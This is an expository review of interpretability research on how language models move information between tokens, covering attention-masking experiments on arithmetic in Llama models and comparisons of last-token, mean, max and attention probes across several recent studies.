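After the waiting layers, they changed the attention masks. Every token except the last could attend only to itself and to the marker that opens the prompt. The last token could attend to all tokens for a few layers, and after that only to itself and the marker. They kept the marker accessible because the model fails without it. The marker cannot carry any information about the numbers, because no token comes before it and its state is the same in every prompt.

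Mamidanna and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 31, so their layer 15 produces Yan's state L16. The table shows the two numberings for the smallest reduced model that worked. That model has 15 waiting layers, although the paper says 14 at one point.

| Stage | Layers, counted from 0 | States in Yan's numbering |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens wait | 0 to 14 | L1 to L15 |
| The last token reads the others | 15 and 16 | L16 and L17 |
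| The last token works alone | 17 to 31 | L18 to L32 |

Performance stayed high with up to 15 waiting layers and collapsed with 16, so the numbers must start to move between tokens by layer 15. Preventing the earlier tokens from attending to each other after that did not reduce performance further, and the last token needed to attend to them in only two layers. The resulting model solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solves.

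### How far the result extends

Mamidanna and colleagues applied the same reduction to other calculations and to Llama-3.1-8B. "Solved" is the share of problems that the full model gets right, and "kept" is the share of those that the reduced model also gets right ("faithfulness" in the paper).

| Task | Llama-3-8B: solved | Llama-3-8B: kept | Llama-3.1-8B: solved | Llama-3.1-8B: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
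| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

The result is strong for most three-number problems, except A − B + C on Llama-3-8B, which the full model usually gets wrong too. The result is much weaker for multiplication, and in Llama-3.1-8B about half of the correct products depend on something the reduction removed.

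Oddly, the reduced models keep fewer answers for A + B than for A + B + C, even though A + B is easier. The cause seems to be the prompt's wording rather than the arithmetic. The reduced Llama-3-8B kept every answer when the prompt was "The sum of A and B is" instead of "A+B=". But it kept at most 2% of the answers to short word problems about cookies and to questions about the output of a Python program, although the full model solved over 99% of both.

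The older models Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B could wait for only about 11 layers before performance dropped badly. Mamidanna and colleagues settled on 9 waiting layers for both, followed by 7 transfer layers in Pythia and 8 in GPT-J. The reduced versions kept only 44% to 79% of the correct answers, depending on the operation. Both kept the largest share on multiplication, but the full models solve only 13% and 32% of multiplication problems, and the ones they solve may be the easiest.

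### Why the sum must come from the last token

In the reduced model, the state at each number depends only on that number, because of the averaging during the waiting layers and the mask afterwards. The second number's position therefore cannot hold A + B, and no position before the last can hold the total. The last token starts from a fixed state, receives the numbers in layers 15 and 16, and then has no further access to them. If the model still outputs the right total, it must have combined the numbers at the last token.

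The earlier states contain no information about the total beyond what one number gives, so this argument holds for any kind of probe. Luck doesn't explain the result either, since there are 301 possible totals. The pattern differs from two-step factual recall, where models find the first answer at an earlier token.

The attention heads may explain why two transfer layers are necessary. Mamidanna and colleagues removed the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 one at a time, starting with the least important. With 59 heads removed, accuracy on A + B + C was still 95.5%. Among the remaining heads, two in layer 15 attend mainly to the second and third numbers, and one in layer 16 attends to the first. If these heads carry most of the information, the last token does not have all three numbers until layer 16.

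Yan's curve for the exact sum rises steeply from L16 to L19, and the two transfer layers produce L16 and L17. The first part of the rise could therefore reflect the arrival of the numbers, while the part after L17 more likely reflects calculation. The alignment is only approximate, because Yan used the Instruct version of the model and sums of two numbers.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* traces basic arithmetic in language models to a sparse set of neurons that act as simple heuristics. Each neuron detects a pattern in the input numbers and promotes the matching answers, and the paper proposes that many such neurons together produce the correct result. So even though Yan's probes can read a carry at the last token, the model might not add digit by digit and carry, as a person does in column addition.

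### Why simpler ways of waiting failed

Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways to make the tokens wait in Llama-3-8B. The first copied each token's input embedding straight to layer 15. The second used an average over prompts made of random tokens from the whole vocabulary. The third let each token attend only to itself and the opening marker throughout the waiting layers. The fourth ran each token through those layers in a separate prompt containing only the marker and that token. None of these reduced models answered any problem correctly.

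All four methods stop the numbers from mixing, as the successful method does, but they also change what layer 15 receives. Layer 15 does not normally receive raw embeddings. An average over random text does not reflect that the prompt is a calculation, and a number processed alone lacks any sign that it is part of a sum. Averaging over real arithmetic prompts keeps this context and removes only the other numbers.

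The simpler methods' failures show only that the later layers need inputs close to what they normally receive, as with the zeroed states in the punctuation experiments. Had the researchers tried only those methods, they might have wrongly concluded that the numbers must mix in the early layers. The poor results on word problems and Python programs need the same caution. The model may route the numbers differently in those prompts, or the reduced model may lack some understanding of the text that the full model builds by exchanging information between tokens.

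### What the full model normally does

The reduced model shows that calculation at the last token is sufficient, but the full model might also add A and B at the second number. If either calculation could produce the answer alone, the reduced model would work just as well without the one at the second number.

Some results show that the full model does more than the reduced one. In the full Llama-3-8B, preventing the last token from reading the others in layer 13 alone hurts performance on A − B − C. The reduced model has no such transfer in layer 13, yet it keeps 99.5% of the correct answers to these problems. Yan's probes for the order of the numbers also support this, since they peak by about layer 14. Information about both numbers must therefore reach the last token before the two transfer layers, even though the reduced model can add without this early transfer.

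Other results suggest that the main route is the same in the full model. Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to other tokens in the full model, one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 affected all but two. The same drops could occur if these layers moved a finished total. But the heads that matter for A + B + C are the same in the full and reduced models, including the one that attends to the first number. The state at the first number cannot depend on the later numbers, so this head can carry only A. It would be unnecessary if the model had already added everything up at an earlier token.

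*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) also tested the unreduced Llama-3-8B, on sums of two numbers. Switching off all attention from layer 17 onwards (counted from 0) had almost no effect, while switching it off from layer 16 onwards reduced accuracy to about zero. Yan also replaced only the last token's state with the one from a different problem. The model never gave the other problem's answer when the state was replaced at any layer up to 16, and always did from layer 17 onwards.

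Both studies find that the transfer ends at layer 16, but they agree less about layer 15. When Yan replaced the states of all the other tokens at layer 16, the model gave the other problem's answer about 99% of the time, so what the last token had received in layer 15 hardly mattered. Differences between the prompts may explain this discrepancy. The swap also cannot show where the model adds, because the replaced states could contain either the separate numbers or their sum.

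Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, looked directly for results at the earlier tokens. They used Patchscopes, in which the model itself decodes an inserted state, on expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2). In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they could decode each number at its own position, but they could decode the intermediate result (4) and the final result (7) only at the last token. Both results became decodable at about layer 31 of 48, as the numbers faded at their own positions. For one group of expressions, the intermediate result then faded while the final result became clearer. This suggests that the model works through the steps at one token over successive layers. The failure to decode 4 at an earlier token agrees with the evidence from the Llama heads, though it does not prove that 4 is absent there.

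Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) isolated partial sums in three-number problems in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. A partial sum that forms at the last token is compatible with the reduced model. But if it forms at the second number and affects the answer from there, the full model has a route to the answer that the reduced model lacks.

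## Yes-or-no judgements: the judged text compared with the answer tokens

The arithmetic experiments located the addition by cutting off attention between tokens. An approach that takes less compute is to probe for the same label at both the judged text and the answer tokens. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this with more than half a million probing runs in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*.

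### Five tasks and two places to probe

Each model judges a text and answers "yes" or "no". Each of the five tasks has 5,000 texts. In the examples, the words in brackets decide the label.

| Task | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Is the text grammatical? | The [patients/patient] care for Adam. |
| StereoSet | Does it contain a stereotype? | The [strong/weak] mover carried the couch to the truck. |
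| oLMpics | Is its reasoning consistent? | It was [not/really] manly, it was really unmanly. |
| EWOK | Is it plausible? | Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's [parent/child]. |
| ToM | Does the last sentence fit the story before it? | The banana is in the [green basket/red cupboard]. |

The main experiments use Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompt puts the instruction before or after the text, or uses four labelled examples instead of an instruction. On average, the models answer about 63% to 66% of the questions correctly.

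At every layer, Waldis and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens in the judged text and trained a linear probe on the average to predict the correct label, which is not always the model's answer. They did the same with the output tokens. They ran each probe 20 times, using five random seeds for each of four data splits.

### A lag of two layers

Probe accuracy, averaged over models and tasks, peaks around layer 15 on the judged text and around layer 17 on the output. Waldis and colleagues consider this consistent with information passing from the text to the output after a delay. If so, the label at the output was moved there from the text.

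The two-layer difference is small and may come from averaging the models' curves. Llama and OLMo peak in the middle layers, while Qwen peaks in the upper third. OLMo's labels are slightly more readable than Llama's in the text but much less readable at the output. If OLMo's output curve rises less, Qwen's late peak has more influence on the average output curve, which could then peak later than the average text curve even if no single model had a lag.

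A real lag would also fit a model that combines pieces of the text at the output, as Llama does with numbers. The study also found almost no correlation (0.02) between accuracy on the text and accuracy on the output across models, tasks and prompts. This counts against simple copying, which one would expect to make the output more readable where the text is more readable.

*Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of toxic language, draws a similar conclusion. Probes predicted how toxic a prompt was from the model's states, averaged over either the prompt or the text the model wrote next. The correlation between predicted and actual toxicity reached 0.83 in the prompt and 0.73 in the new text, where it took six layers to exceed 0.60. The study attributes this slow rise to gradual transfer through attention. But more toxic prompts also led to more toxic continuations,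 so the new words themselves contain some information about the prompt's toxicity.

### Stable in the text, variable at the output

Varying the prompt arrangement changed probe accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points on the judged text and 2.2 points on the output. Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mainly affect how a model produces its answer and have little effect on how it processes the text.

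Placing the text before the instruction serves as a control, because the causal mask then prevents the text's tokens from attending to the instruction. The small spread therefore means that the label is about equally readable from those tokens whether or not they can attend to the instruction.

Waldis and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare the probes with the models' behaviour. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of conditions that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation with the models' accuracy was 0.62 for probes on the output and −0.15 for probes on the text. If there are no ties, 0.62 means that the two measures rank 81% of the pairs in the same order.

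The negative value for the text pools different tasks, and a task can have a readable label but still be hard to answer, so the value does not show that readable labels make a model answer worse. Within each task, the correlation across individual items is positive for the text (0.15 to 0.37), though always lower than for the output (0.22 to 0.70).

### Hiding the instruction

Waldis and colleagues also blocked attention to the instruction in prompts that began with it. Hiding the instruction from all later tokens lowered the models' accuracy by 58 points, probe accuracy on the output by 3.0 points and probe accuracy on the text by 0.8 points. Hiding it only from the judged text lowered the models' accuracy by 4.0 points and probe accuracy on the text by 0.8 points again.

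The two losses of 0.8 points are not independent evidence, because both interventions hide the instruction from the judged text, and the states there cannot depend on later tokens. The natural control is better support, because the models lose about 3 points when the instruction comes after the text, close to the 4 points lost from blocking.

The effect differed between tasks, which the averages don't show. Blocking attention from the text to the instruction lowered accuracy by 13 points on the grammar task but raised it by 6 points on the stories about where people put things. Blocking one route can also leave indirect routes open. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), blocking one attention route had an effect with a minimal prompt but none with a prompt that had over a hundred template tokens. The paper suggests that information in the long prompt may have travelled through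 the template tokens instead. Information could take a similar route through any tokens between the instruction and the text.

Most of the 58-point loss is not a loss of judgement. The models are left with about 8% correct answers, whereas guessing "yes" or "no" would give 50%. A model without access to the question is unlikely to write either word. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the loss of formatting cues from the loss of task information, and they treat the 58 points as an upper limit.

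These experiments show that the label becomes readable without the instruction in the text. They do not test whether the output receives the label from the text, because the output could still attend to the text in both interventions. Testing that would require blocking attention from the output to the text at different layers, as Geva and colleagues did for the subjects of factual prompts.

### Which output token did they probe?

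Each answer is one token, but Waldis and colleagues do not specify which state represents it. It could be the state at the last position before the answer, from which the model predicts "yes" or "no", or the state at the answer token, which exists only if the model runs again with that token as input.

The difference is large in the early layers. If the prompt always ends with the same token, a probe at the position before the answer starts at chance at layer 0. At the generated word, the layer-0 state is the embedding of "yes" or "no". With equally many positive and negative texts, the best probe there repeats the model's answer, or reverses it if the model is usually wrong. When it repeats the answer, its accuracy equals the model's own, even though the embedding contains no information about the text beyond that answer.

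The agreement between the probe and the model's answers helps to tell the two apart. Suppose that the model is right on a share p of the texts, the probe is right on a share q, and their errors are independent. They then agree on a share

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the texts. With p = 0.66, this is 50% for a probe at chance and 58% for a probe with 75% accuracy. So at the position before the answer, agreement should start low and rise as the probe improves. At the generated word, it should start near 100% and fall as information from the text allows the probe to overrule a wrong answer.

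Waldis and colleagues report that agreement at the output is highest in the early layers and gradually declines. This suggests that their output states include the generated word, but the evidence isn't conclusive because they don't define their measure of agreement. On their project page, they give maximum values of 60% for the output and 35% for the text. These are hard to interpret as plain agreement, since two unrelated yes-or-no predictions agree about half the time.

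If the probe does read the answer word, some of the main findings follow partly from the experiment's design. Probe accuracy at the output would track the models' own accuracy across prompts because the probe's input includes the answer. From the smallest to the largest model, probe accuracy at the output rose by 46% in Qwen and 30% in OLMo, compared with 30% and 20% in the judged text. Waldis and colleagues infer that larger models mainly improve at expressing what they encode, but the larger gain at the output may come partly from larger models giving better answers.

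However, the output states must contain information about the label beyond the answer word. When the instruction was hidden from all later tokens, only about 8% of the models' answers were correct. Unless their remaining "yes" and "no" answers were mostly wrong, a probe that could read only those two words would then be at most 54% accurate, at least 12 points below the 66% it could reach before. The reported loss was only 3.0 points, although this single figure covers all layers, so the loss in the early ones could be larger.

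Another of their experiments could have settled the question. They swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" on randomly chosen texts, so that the answer word alone no longer indicated the label. A probe that relied on the word would fall to chance. They describe the effect on the output probes as minor in the text but substantial in the caption of the corresponding figure.

### A model that always answers YES

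Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe at the answer token still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, tested on types of argument absent from its training data.

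The AUC was at most 0.60 through layer 4 and levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16. Villuri and colleagues interpret this rise as a sign of a computed judgement rather than a surface cue. But the probed token is always YES, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the judgement was computed.

The controls are more convincing. Some invalid conclusions contain the same words as the valid ones in a different order, so a probe on their averaged embeddings could not tell them apart. On 73 such conclusions, nearly all exact rearrangements, the probe reached an AUC of 0.897. Some rearrangements are implausible even without the premises, but on those that swap who does what to whom, the AUC fell from 0.915 with the premises to 0.592 without them. The model must have combined the premises with the conclusion, though it may have done so before the answer token.

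For the 4B and 8B models, whose answers vary, Villuri and colleagues probed the last input token instead. As expected, the AUC at that token was exactly 0.500 at layer 0. The 4B model answered 82 questions wrongly, and the probe gave the correct verdict on 63.4% of them. A probe that only predicted the model's answer would have been wrong on all 82.

This check is useful because, as in the biographies, the state just before an answer contains the coming answer by the final layer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) checks that position differently, by removing the direction the output layer uses to distinguish the two answer words and then refitting the probe. In one Llama-8B experiment, the result hardly changed (0.998 before, 0.997 after), so the probe did not depend on that direction.

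Longer answers contain more information for a probe to use than a single word does. When Villuri and colleagues had the models write the conclusions themselves, a baseline using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the probe did in the 4B model (0.947 against 0.818 under strict grading). The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be recognised from the text alone. It therefore helps to probe the tokens in and around an answer separately. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) probes the token before the answer, its first and last tokens, and the token after it.

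### Averages when one word decides the label

Reading from the judged text has a different problem, because the states at many of its tokens cannot contain information about the label. In "The patients care for Adam" and "The patient care for Adam", the state at "The" is identical. In the stories, everything before the final location is identical, so only the states at the last few tokens can differ.

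Suppose that a text has n tokens, and that the label changes the states of k of them by an amount s along the probe's direction. Averaging reduces this difference to sk/n. If unrelated variation is independent between tokens, with standard deviation σ at each, averaging reduces it to σ/√n. The ratio of signal to noise is then

(k / √n) × (s / σ)

where s/σ is the ratio at a single informative token. With 4 informative tokens out of 100, the average has only 0.4 times the ratio of one such token. With 6 out of 9, it has twice that ratio. So accuracy on the judged text depends on its length and on where the deciding word stands. The peak at layer 15 also need not be the layer at which the label is most readable at the deciding word. Other ways of reading a text, such as a single token or learned weights, involve different trade-offs.

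By this calculation, the stories should be hard for a probe to classify, but Waldis and colleagues report relatively high accuracy for them. The signal may be strong, or the choice of words may be enough to predict the label. At layer 0, the average over the judged text is the average of its input embeddings, which is the pooled embedding baseline. If the curve for the judged text includes layer 0, its starting point shows how well the words alone predict the label, and only the rise above it needs another explanation. The curves for five sizes of Qwen start at similar accuracy and separate in later layers, as expected if the early layers mostly reflect cues in the words.

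Averaging also makes the two versions of a text nearly identical, so probe accuracy can depend on whether both versions are on the same side of the train-test split. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) measured this effect on another dataset of paired examples. When one member of a pair was in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe tended to give the test example the label of its near-copy, which was wrong. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, compared with 0.56 when pairs stayed together. Waldis and colleagues do not say whether they kept pairs together. If they did not, accuracy on the judged text could be too low, especially in early layers, where the two versions differ least. Some of the rise with depth would then come from the split.

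## One token, an average of tokens, or learned weights

When a probe reads the average of all the token representations in a text, its accuracy may come from only two or three tokens. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) identified these tokens for several standard probing tasks. Earlier work had mostly examined the layer at which BERT encodes a property, and Mohebbi et al. also examined the position in the sentence.

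### Two swapped words in BERT

In one task, the probe must detect whether two neighbouring words, such as "at" and "the", have been swapped. At each of BERT's 12 layers, Mohebbi and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens except the opening marker and trained a classifier on 100,000 sentences. They also compared the average with the opening marker alone, then the usual choice. The marker's accuracies below are calculated from the differences they report.

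| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of tokens | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Opening marker | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

A swap changes neither the list of words nor the list of positions, so it barely changes the average of the input embeddings. The rise in the first row is therefore good evidence that BERT makes the swap linearly readable. The second row clearly shows the confound. At layer 3, the average already gives 84% accuracy and the marker only 65%, so much of the later rise in the marker's accuracy may come from information arriving from other tokens.

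To find the source, Mohebbi and colleagues gave each token the score

(∂y/∂m) · h(i)

where y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, m is the average state and h(i) is the state at token i. The score is high if moving the average towards that token's state would make the classifier more confident in the correct label. In sentences with a swap, the two swapped words stood out, and they did so increasingly over the first few layers. The original sentences showed no such pattern.

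These scores explain the classifier, so Mohebbi and colleagues also compared the states directly by measuring how much each token's state changed when they swapped two words. The states of the swapped words changed much more than the others, and the size of the change followed the accuracy curve across layers. Changes in attention were also concentrated around the swapped pair. But a swapped word has a new position and new neighbours, so its state would change even if the new order were normal. A comparison with swaps that don't create an error would show how much of the change is due to the error.

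Another task reverses two clauses, as in "i cut myself and the glass broke". The change appeared mainly at "and" or "but". In the upper layers, probes on the opening marker were up to 4 points more accurate than probes on the token average, possibly because averaging dilutes the signal from a single word.

### Four ways to get one score

Let h(1) to h(n) be the states of a text at one layer. The table gives four common ways to turn them into one score, leaving out the constant. They follow the definitions in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

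| Method | Score | What the probe does |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | w · h(n) | Reads one state |
| Mean | (1/n) Σᵢ w · h(i) | Gives every token the same weight |
| Maximum | maxᵢ w · h(i) | Keeps only the highest-scoring token |
| Attention probe | Σᵢ α(i) (v · h(i)) | Learns which tokens to weight |

The attention probe's weights are

α(i) = exp(q · h(i)) / Σₖ exp(q · h(k))

so it learns two vectors: q determines how much weight a token gets, and v determines what the probe reads from it.

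A probe that reads only the last token can use information from earlier tokens only if the model's attention has brought it to that position. The other three methods add a step outside the model. The mean weights every position equally, the maximum can pick a different position in each text, and the attention probe computes new weights for each text from the states themselves. In all four cases, the model may also have moved information between tokens before the probe reads them.

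An attention probe becomes a mean probe if q is zero, because all the weights are then equal. If it also has a very large bias for later positions, it becomes a last-token probe. A softmax probe, which uses the token scores themselves to set the weights, gives a score between their mean and their maximum. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 3, the mean is 1, the maximum is 3 and the softmax score is 2.73.

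"Max pooling" can mean taking the highest token score, or taking the maximum of each number in the state across tokens before scoring. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses the second method. If two tokens have states (1, 0) and (0, 1), this method gives (1, 1), a state that occurs at neither token. With probe weights of 1 and 1, the pooled state scores 2, while the highest token score is 1.

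### What an attention probe can compute by itself

An attention probe can do more than collect. Take again the four statements that pair Paris and Rome with France and Italy, and suppose that the probe reads only the input embeddings of the two names. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four correctly. The same limit holds for an attention probe with one set of weights. Its score exceeds a threshold t exactly when

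Σᵢ exp(q · h(i)) (v · h(i) − t) > 0

because the denominator of the weights is always positive. The left-hand side is a city part plus a country part, so the earlier argument applies.

Many attention probes have several heads, each with its own q and v, and add up their outputs. Two heads are enough to solve the problem. In one solution, both heads read 0 from a city, while the first reads 1 from a country and the second reads −1. Each head's output is then the weight it puts on the country, with the sign flipped in the second head. In both heads, q · h is 0 for Paris and 10 for Rome. For France and Italy, it is 5 and 15 in the first head, and −5 and 5 in the second.

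| Statement | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, France (true) | 0.993 | −0.007 | 0.987 |
| Rome, Italy (true) | 0.993 | −0.007 | 0.987 |
| Paris, Italy (false) | 1.000 | −0.993 | 0.007 |
| Rome, France (false) | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates true from false, although the language model has only looked up the embeddings. The probe itself has compared the names. This would not work for cities missing from the probe's training data, unless their embeddings already indicated the country. But because a multi-head probe can make such comparisons, its success is weaker evidence of computation by the model than a linear probe's success. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) passes each state through a small neural network before the attention step, so its probes can also compute new features at each token.

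### Results depend on the data

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared these methods on two small Gemma models. On the MOSAIC collection of datasets, which includes news topics, banking questions and jailbreak attempts, mean probes generally did better than last-token probes. On the Neurons-In-A-Haystack collection, last-token probes generally did better.

On MOSAIC, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, but those with a single head gave mixed results. On the second collection, a single head was enough to beat the mean, but even eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. A last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe, so the attention probe could have matched it every time, but training did not always find that solution. The choice of optimiser also affected how well mean probes did. Differences of a few points between methods may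 therefore reflect how well each probe trained rather than where the model keeps the information.

An attention probe's learned weights can show what it uses. On a set of short biographies, EleutherAI's single-head probe attended to gender-related words. A probe could find such words in the input embeddings, so we would learn little about the model from its accuracy. The weights make an attention probe easier to check than a last-token probe, whose input has already passed through the model's own attention.

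Learned weights can also be a disadvantage. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a single-head attention probe did consistently worse than a mean probe at classifying a model's answers when the classes were unbalanced. The paper suggests this is because the attention probe must also learn which tokens matter, and it has few examples to learn from when one class is rare.

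Even within one study, the best method can change from task to task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looks for environmental, social and governance content in sentences, and the last token did best for environmental content while max pooling did best for social and governance content. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averaging the last few tokens often matched or slightly beat the last token on one dataset, but often did worse on another.

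### Eight of twelve comparisons

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the last token did better than pooling. They tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on true and false answers to questions and on positive and negative Yelp reviews. Their probe direction is the difference between the average states of the two classes, adjusted for the variation within each class. The table gives the AUC at the last token and the change with each kind of pooling. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

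| Property | Model | Last token | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| Truth | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

The last token was significantly better in 8 of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. But six of those eight were comparisons with the maximum, and that test favored the last token because Sadeghi and Becker fitted a direction on last-token states and then used it to score every token. They point out that the result shows the direction does not carry over to other positions, and that a direction fitted on all tokens might do better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's test of last-token truth probes on every token had the same weakness.

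Sadeghi and Becker fitted a new direction on the averaged states, so the comparison with the mean is fairer. The mean was significantly worse in two of six cases, both for truth, and by less than 0.02. For sentiment, it was slightly but not significantly better in all three models. They suggest that this is because sentiment is spread over the whole review.

The high scores for sentiment at the last token are still evidence about how the models route information. The probe read only the first 120 words of each review, so in longer reviews the last token could be any word, often in the middle of a sentence. Information about the whole review was apparently present even at that arbitrary word. As with the commas in film reviews, the models may have moved it there from earlier tokens.

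### Preferences at the end of a message

A chat model's input has a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, a token that names the assistant and a line break. These are natural places to probe because the whole message comes before them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) compared them with an average over the message's tokens.

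They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a story, and used thousands of these choices to calculate a score for each task. They then gave the model one task at a time and trained linear probes to predict its score. Probes on the three fixed tokens performed almost equally well, with correlations within 0.01 of each other, while probes on the average over the task's tokens were visibly worse. They did not test the average on their second model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

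The average may have given a lower result because averaging diluted the signal, as with the yes-or-no judgements, rather than because the task's own tokens hold less information about preference. An attention probe on those tokens could help to tell whether the information is missing or only diluted.

At the fixed tokens, the correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2 and rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35. Attention must have brought in all the information behind the early result, as it must at any fixed token. That information could be just the topic, since topic words have some predictive value if a model dislikes harmful requests and likes mathematics. A probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model did worse than the probes on both chat models, so the content of the task does not seem to explain all of the chat-model probes' accuracy.

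Gilg and colleagues ran two interventions on Gemma that suggest different positions matter at different depths. In prompts that offered two tasks, adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other could almost completely determine which task the model chose. The effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26 and strongest at layer 23. They also replaced the state at the end-of-turn marker with the state from a prompt that had the same two tasks in reverse order. This had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect at layer 35.

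This order fits a model that evaluates the tasks at their own tokens, moves the result to the end-of-turn marker and reads it from there. If so, the rise in accuracy at the marker up to layer 26 would partly reflect the evaluation arriving. But part of the state at the marker seems to indicate only whether to pick the first or the second task. When Gilg and colleagues put two unrelated tasks into the prompt that received the new state, that state still reversed 31% of the choices, compared with 84% for the original tasks.

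Here too, an accurate probe may not have found a direction that the model relies on. The probe was more accurate in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma, but steering with it had only about a fifteenth of the effect. Even in Gemma, removing the direction from every token left 98% to 99% of the choices unchanged. Sadeghi and Becker report the opposite for their Gemma model, where the plain difference between the average states for true and false answers had an AUC of only 0.596 as a probe, but adding it to the states changed the model's answers.

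### An answer spread over a chain of reasoning

The choice of position matters even more for reasoning models because they write hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early one can predict a model's answer. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and the questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the four-option multiple-choice test MMLU.

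They trained one attention probe per layer to predict the letter the model eventually chose, correct or not. They trained the probe on random initial portions of the text so that it would learn to predict from any point. In testing, they applied it at every point in 528 held-out responses, averaged the accuracy over the points in each response, and then averaged over responses. The table gives the best layer for each probe.

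| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.98% |
| Linear probe on one token | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.24% |

Boppana and colleagues report chance accuracy as 28%, so the linear probe learned very little. They conclude that the model does not keep its answer at every token, and that a probe has to combine tokens to find it.

The size of the gap could also have other causes. The linear probe used a single direction for every token in the response, from line breaks to the last word before the answer, so it would fail even if the model held the answer at many of these tokens but in different directions. The letter should be easy to read at least just before the model writes it, as with the employer in the biographies, but an average over thousands of positions hides this.

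The linear probe also used the learning rate and other settings that worked best for the attention probe. The attention probe's accuracy ranged from 25.5% to 88.0% across the nine combinations of settings tested, so a linear probe with its own settings might have done better. Unlike the linear probe, the attention probe sees all the tokens so far and learns how to weight them. A mean probe would have helped separate the effects of these two differences.

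### What the random labels exclude

As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical attention probe on random letters. It predicted the model's answers no better than chance, so neither letter frequency nor averaging over positions produces a high score by itself.

The random-label test does not show, as they conclude, that the attention probe reads out information instead of doing extra computation. If the labels are random, no rule would apply to new questions, so even a very powerful probe should end up at chance. The two-head probe for cities and countries compares the names by itself when trained on correct labels, but it would also fail on new examples if trained on random ones. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* raises the same problem for sums, because a probe that predicts the correct result may have read it from the model or learned to add the numbers.

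The attention probe is much more likely to have learned to combine clues than to answer the questions itself, since the questions cover 57 subjects and it had fewer than 5,000 training examples. Suppose three tokens each rule out one option. The state at the first lowers the probe's score for A by 1, the state at the second does the same for B, and the state at the third for C. With equal weights, the average scores are −1/3 for A, B and C and 0 for D, so the probe predicts D even though no state in the model identifies D. A linear probe on any one of the three tokens could exclude only one option.

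The results by layer are better evidence than the control. In DeepSeek-R1, the attention probe became accurate quite suddenly at about layer 20 and remained so up to layer 60. Since the probe can read every position, this rise cannot just reflect information arriving at one chosen token. If the words of the question and the reasoning had been enough, the probe could have succeeded in the early layers as well. The model seems to make something about the answer linearly readable at around layer 20, at one or more positions. In GPT-OSS, the second large model in the study, the probe already had some success in the first few layers, so the words themselves may contribute more there. The evidence from layers is also less secure because most of the probes failed in a smaller 14-billion-parameter model while a few succeeded, which Boppana and colleagues suspect was a training problem.

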